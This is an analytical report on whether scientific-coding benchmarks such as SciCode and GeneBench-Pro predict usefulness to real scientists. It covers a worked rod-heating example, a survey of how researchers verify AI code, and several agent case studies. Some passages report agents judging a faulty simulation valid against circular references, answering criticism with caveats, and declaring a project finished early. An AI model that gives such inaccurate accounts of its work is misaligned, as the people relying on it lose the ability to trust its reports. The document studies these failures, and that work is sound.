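By mid-2026, the best model could write nearly all of SciCode's corrected functions when the prompt included the background. How much this helps scientists depends on how closely their work resembles a SciCode problem. For example, an engineer might want to know how hot a metal rod gets when a current runs through it. A benchmark problem would state what happens at each end of the rod, which equation to solve and how fine a grid to use. The test would contain the right temperature, and the task would end when the program's output matched it.

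In practice, the engineer has to find out how the rod is mounted, decide whether the warm-up period matters, and choose a method. The engineer needs the program because nobody knows the right temperature. The engineer also has to decide when the result is reliable enough to use, because no test shows when the work is finished.

### A program that runs with the wrong boundary condition

Suppose the current heats the rod evenly, a cooling block keeps the left end at a fixed temperature, and insulation stops heat from leaving through the right end or the sides. If *T* is the temperature above that of the block, the equation and its boundary conditions are

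$$-k\frac{d^2T}{dx^2} = q, \qquad T(0) = 0, \qquad \frac{dT}{dx}(L) = 0$$

where *q* is the heat produced per unit volume, *k* the rod's conductivity and *L* its length. The rod is hottest at the right end, where $T = qL^2/(2k)$.

Now suppose an AI model writes a program that cools both ends, so that the last condition becomes $T(L) = 0$. The hottest point moves to the middle of the rod, where $T = qL^2/(8k)$. If $qL^2/k$ is 80 °C, the true maximum is 40 °C above the block, but the program gives 10 °C. Most of the usual checks would miss this:

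| Check | Result for the faulty program |
|---|---|
| Does the program run and converge? | Yes |
| Does a finer grid change the answer? | No, the maximum is still 10 °C |
| Does as much heat leave the rod as the current produces? | Yes, half of it through each end |
| Does any heat leave through the insulated end? | Yes, which reveals the error |

The last check works only if somebody remembers to test for the insulation. A benchmark with a gold answer of 40 °C would fail the program immediately. An engineer could also solve this example by hand, but few real parts have such a simple shape.

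*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song and Liu, 2026) shows similar errors in simulations of diffusion in a cavity. Code with the wrong boundary condition, source or starting state still produces a plausible picture. Song and Liu also tested models on 220 cases, with repairs aimed only at getting the code to run. The repairs got more programs to run, but for each of the three main models, 39–40% of all cases ended with a program that ran and solved the wrong physics.

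Song and Liu look for such errors by comparing the mathematics in the code with the intended equations, and they give the model a list of the differences. This method needs no gold answer, but somebody still has to state the intended equations correctly. That gets harder when a simulation combines several processes, such as heat, flow and chemical reactions. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes two classes of failure in AI-assisted simulations of this kind. Neither raises an error message, and both become harder to detect as the processes interact more closely.

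### When an agent checks its own simulation

Agents can test their own code, which probably explains much of their advantage on MMSciCode. But a test needs a reference that doesn't come from the code being tested. In *Solver to System* (2026), an agent using Gemini 3.7 had to judge whether a program for the wave equation was valid. The program included a spurious force that violated conservation laws. The agent declared it valid because saved output matched expected values within the tolerance, but the behaviour it tested came from a simulator that was already wrong.

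In a second case, an agent using the older Gemini 2.5 correctly rejected a program for Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, because the output had grown without bound. But it blamed the shock-speed calculation, which was correct, and missed the reversed sign that caused the problem.

These cases show that no single check is enough. A test of conservation laws could have exposed the faulty wave program, but the faulty rod program passes the equivalent test because its heat balance is correct. Since each is a single case, they don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

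### How scientists check the code

The best evidence on scientists' own checks comes from a survey of 868 researchers who write code, most of them at US universities, in July and August 2025. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts in which respondents described one recent use of AI and how they judged the result:

| Check | Share of accounts |
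|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a plot | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by a colleague | 2.0% |

The two most common checks could easily miss the error in the rod program. Comparing the program's output with a known result is closer to what a benchmark does, but few respondents mentioned it.

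Scientists were more careful with the kind of work that SciCode covers. Of the 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing, 34 described more than one check, and only 7 described no check beyond running the code. Some respondents worked out a value by hand or compared the output with a textbook example. But one used a function with "heavy math that I didn't fully understand" and judged it only by whether it returned the expected results.

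Respondents' confidence in their own judgment barely correlated with the number of checks they reported (0.05) and correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33). A scientist's confidence in the code is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

The figures probably understate how much checking respondents do, because people don't mention everything they do. The researchers also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant an automated test. Most respondents used ChatGPT, often in a browser, so the results may not describe scientists who now work with agents. The survey didn't measure how long the checks took or how many errors remained.

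### Rebuilding an economic model

In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to get AI to do three tasks from his job. The task closest to scientific programming was rebuilding the web interface of GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. GATE has more than 40 parameters and is prone to numerical instability. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that Claude Code received the GATE paper, the original web page with its documentation, descriptions of the graphs and the allowed range for each parameter.

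Claude Code produced a working website that looked good at first, but the researcher considered it unusable. Many of the website's predictions were very different from the official model's, including a change in the size of the world economy that was much too small. It also lacked some features, such as a way to compare two scenarios.

He could tell that the numbers were wrong because there was already an official model to compare them with. If this had been the first version of GATE, the same website might have seemed finished. He thought the numerical part was the hardest, because getting it right would probably mean studying many graphs and revising the code repeatedly.

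This was one person's judgment of a task he had chosen to be difficult, and he spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each of the three. The result is also dated, because later agents rebuilt much larger programs in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, though they could compare their output with the original's until it matched. The researcher estimated a 10% chance that AI would succeed at GATE on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

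### Good engineering, rejected research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it is meant to handle. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors set the questions and graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

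The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was the choice of experiments. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried several ways to detect a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no method could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a kind of "proof by example". Other AI models pointed out many of the same weaknesses in their reviews, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

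They were also poor at deciding when to stop. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer rejected the paper again. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in another harness. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

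A publishable research paper is a much higher standard than working software. The engineering results support Epoch AI's forecast, which is about implementing software. A scientist who had already chosen the right experiments could have saved a lot of work by having these agents run them. One agent found a mistake in its own statistics after a new result seemed to overturn its main finding, so agents can catch some errors without a correct answer to compare against. But Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the code for signs of deception and did not check every calculation for mistakes.

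The study covers only two papers, both in machine learning. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. However, the criticisms are specific, and the researchers published the reviews.

### Judgment in computational biology

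Benchmarks can test some of the choices that SciCode makes for the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems in genetics and related fields. The agent gets a messy dataset, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. It has to look for faults in the data, choose a method and change its plan if the first results don't make sense.

OpenAI simulated the data, so it knows the right answer to each problem. It designed the grading to accept reasonable differences in method and reject plausible but wrong analyses. This avoids a weakness of tests built on historical data, where two sound analyses can give different answers. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems.

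At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in a mode that uses more computing power. That is far below its near-perfect score on SciCode's corrected functions when given the background. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and task length, so judgment may not explain the whole gap. But one reviewer, Lex Flagel, noticed that most agents failed on irregularities in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels. An agent can program the right formula correctly and still get the wrong answer if it applies the formula to mislabelled samples.

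OpenAI built the benchmark and ran the models itself, and it has published only 10 of the problems in full, so independent results would be valuable. OpenAI says that scores were below 5% when it began building an earlier version, and that models could saturate the new one by the end of 2026. If they do, they will have learned to handle many of the irregularities OpenAI simulated. But real data can have faults that nobody thought to simulate, and researchers often have to decide first which quantity to estimate.

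### Epoch AI's four obstacles

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that even imperfect benchmarks reflect some real progress, and that developers design new ones around the weaknesses that remain. It also considers four obstacles to using AI at work and gives software engineering its most favourable rating on each:

| Obstacle | Epoch AI's reason for optimism | Evidence from scientific work |
|---|---|---|
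| Reliability | People can check code quickly relative to the time it saves, and errors are usually cheap | Wrong physics can pass common checks |
| Fitting AI into the work | Engineers already use it and get fast feedback | Many scientists use it, but few mention formal tests |
| Cost | AI is already cost-effective and getting cheaper | A GeneBench-Pro problem costs several dollars to run |
| Specialist data | Code is plentiful, and developers can generate more | Developers can simulate problems with known answers |

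Cost looks manageable, at least for running the models. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that a typical GeneBench-Pro problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, or $4,000 to $8,000 at $200 an hour. The outlook for training data is also fairly good. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the same survey, found that nearly 80% of respondents published research code at least sometimes. But published code can contain errors, so it is less useful for training than code with trustworthy tests.

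Reliability is the weakest of the four ratings for scientific software. Epoch AI is less optimistic about AI assistance with desk research in molecular biology, because people can't easily check the results. The results of a program that analyses genetic data are also hard to check, even though writing the program is software engineering. Mistakes can have serious consequences. For example, coding errors have forced researchers to retract published findings in healthcare and public policy.

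Checking can also cancel out the time saved. Suppose an analysis takes an expert 30 hours, and the expert starts over whenever the AI's answer is wrong. At a success rate of 28.7%, trying AI first saves an average of 0.287 × 30 = 8.6 hours, minus the time spent checking. If the check takes longer than 8.6 hours, the expert would be faster working alone, on average. At a success rate of 90%, the check could take up to 27 hours. Both figures assume that the check finds every wrong answer.

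The evidence on whether AI makes people more productive at work is mixed. Epoch AI cites a 2025 literature review by Becker and colleagues that identified seven productivity studies. Six found gains of 20–70%, and the other, arguably the most rigorous, found a 20% slowdown. In a more recent randomised experiment that O'Brien, Parker and colleagues cite, researchers at Anthropic found no significant gain in efficiency on average, and participants who used an AI assistant became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

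That could make maintenance harder, since somebody has to understand a program to change it. In the survey, 36% of the scientists said their research group reused their code most of the time or always. The benchmarks and trials described here evaluate code soon after a model writes it, so they provide little evidence about whether a research group could still use and correct it years later.

### How much benchmarks leave out

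The Epoch AI researcher who tried to rebuild GATE argues that automatic grading restricts benchmarks to "clean" tasks with a definite end. His main example is GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations. Models soon matched human experts on it, but the effects on the economy remained small.

Two of Epoch AI's benchmark developers disagreed about this problem on its podcast. Greg Burnham thinks people expect too much of benchmarks. In his view, a solved benchmark shows that AI can do similar self-contained tasks, and anyone who claims more should justify it. Tom Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks are useful but thinks it may be inherently hard to fit the complexity of long, real projects into one. In 2020, he would have expected models that could answer GPQA's science questions to have a much larger effect on the world than they did.

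The evidence supports the critics when a scientist wants AI to plan the work as well as write the code. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were good at engineering but poor at judging which experiments to run, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on GeneBench-Pro than on SciCode. But GeneBench-Pro does measure part of this judgment, and OpenAI's results suggest that models are improving, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that benchmarks can't measure judgment at all.

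Much scientific programming is also closer to a benchmark task than the critics imply. Respondents to the survey often took equations from a paper or textbook and asked AI to turn them into code, which resembles SciCode problems that include the scientific background. One said that Claude had simplified the algebra for a difficult equation in minutes, which would otherwise have taken at least a week. A high SciCode score is directly relevant to requests like these, although the scientist still has to check that the equations and boundary conditions fit the problem.
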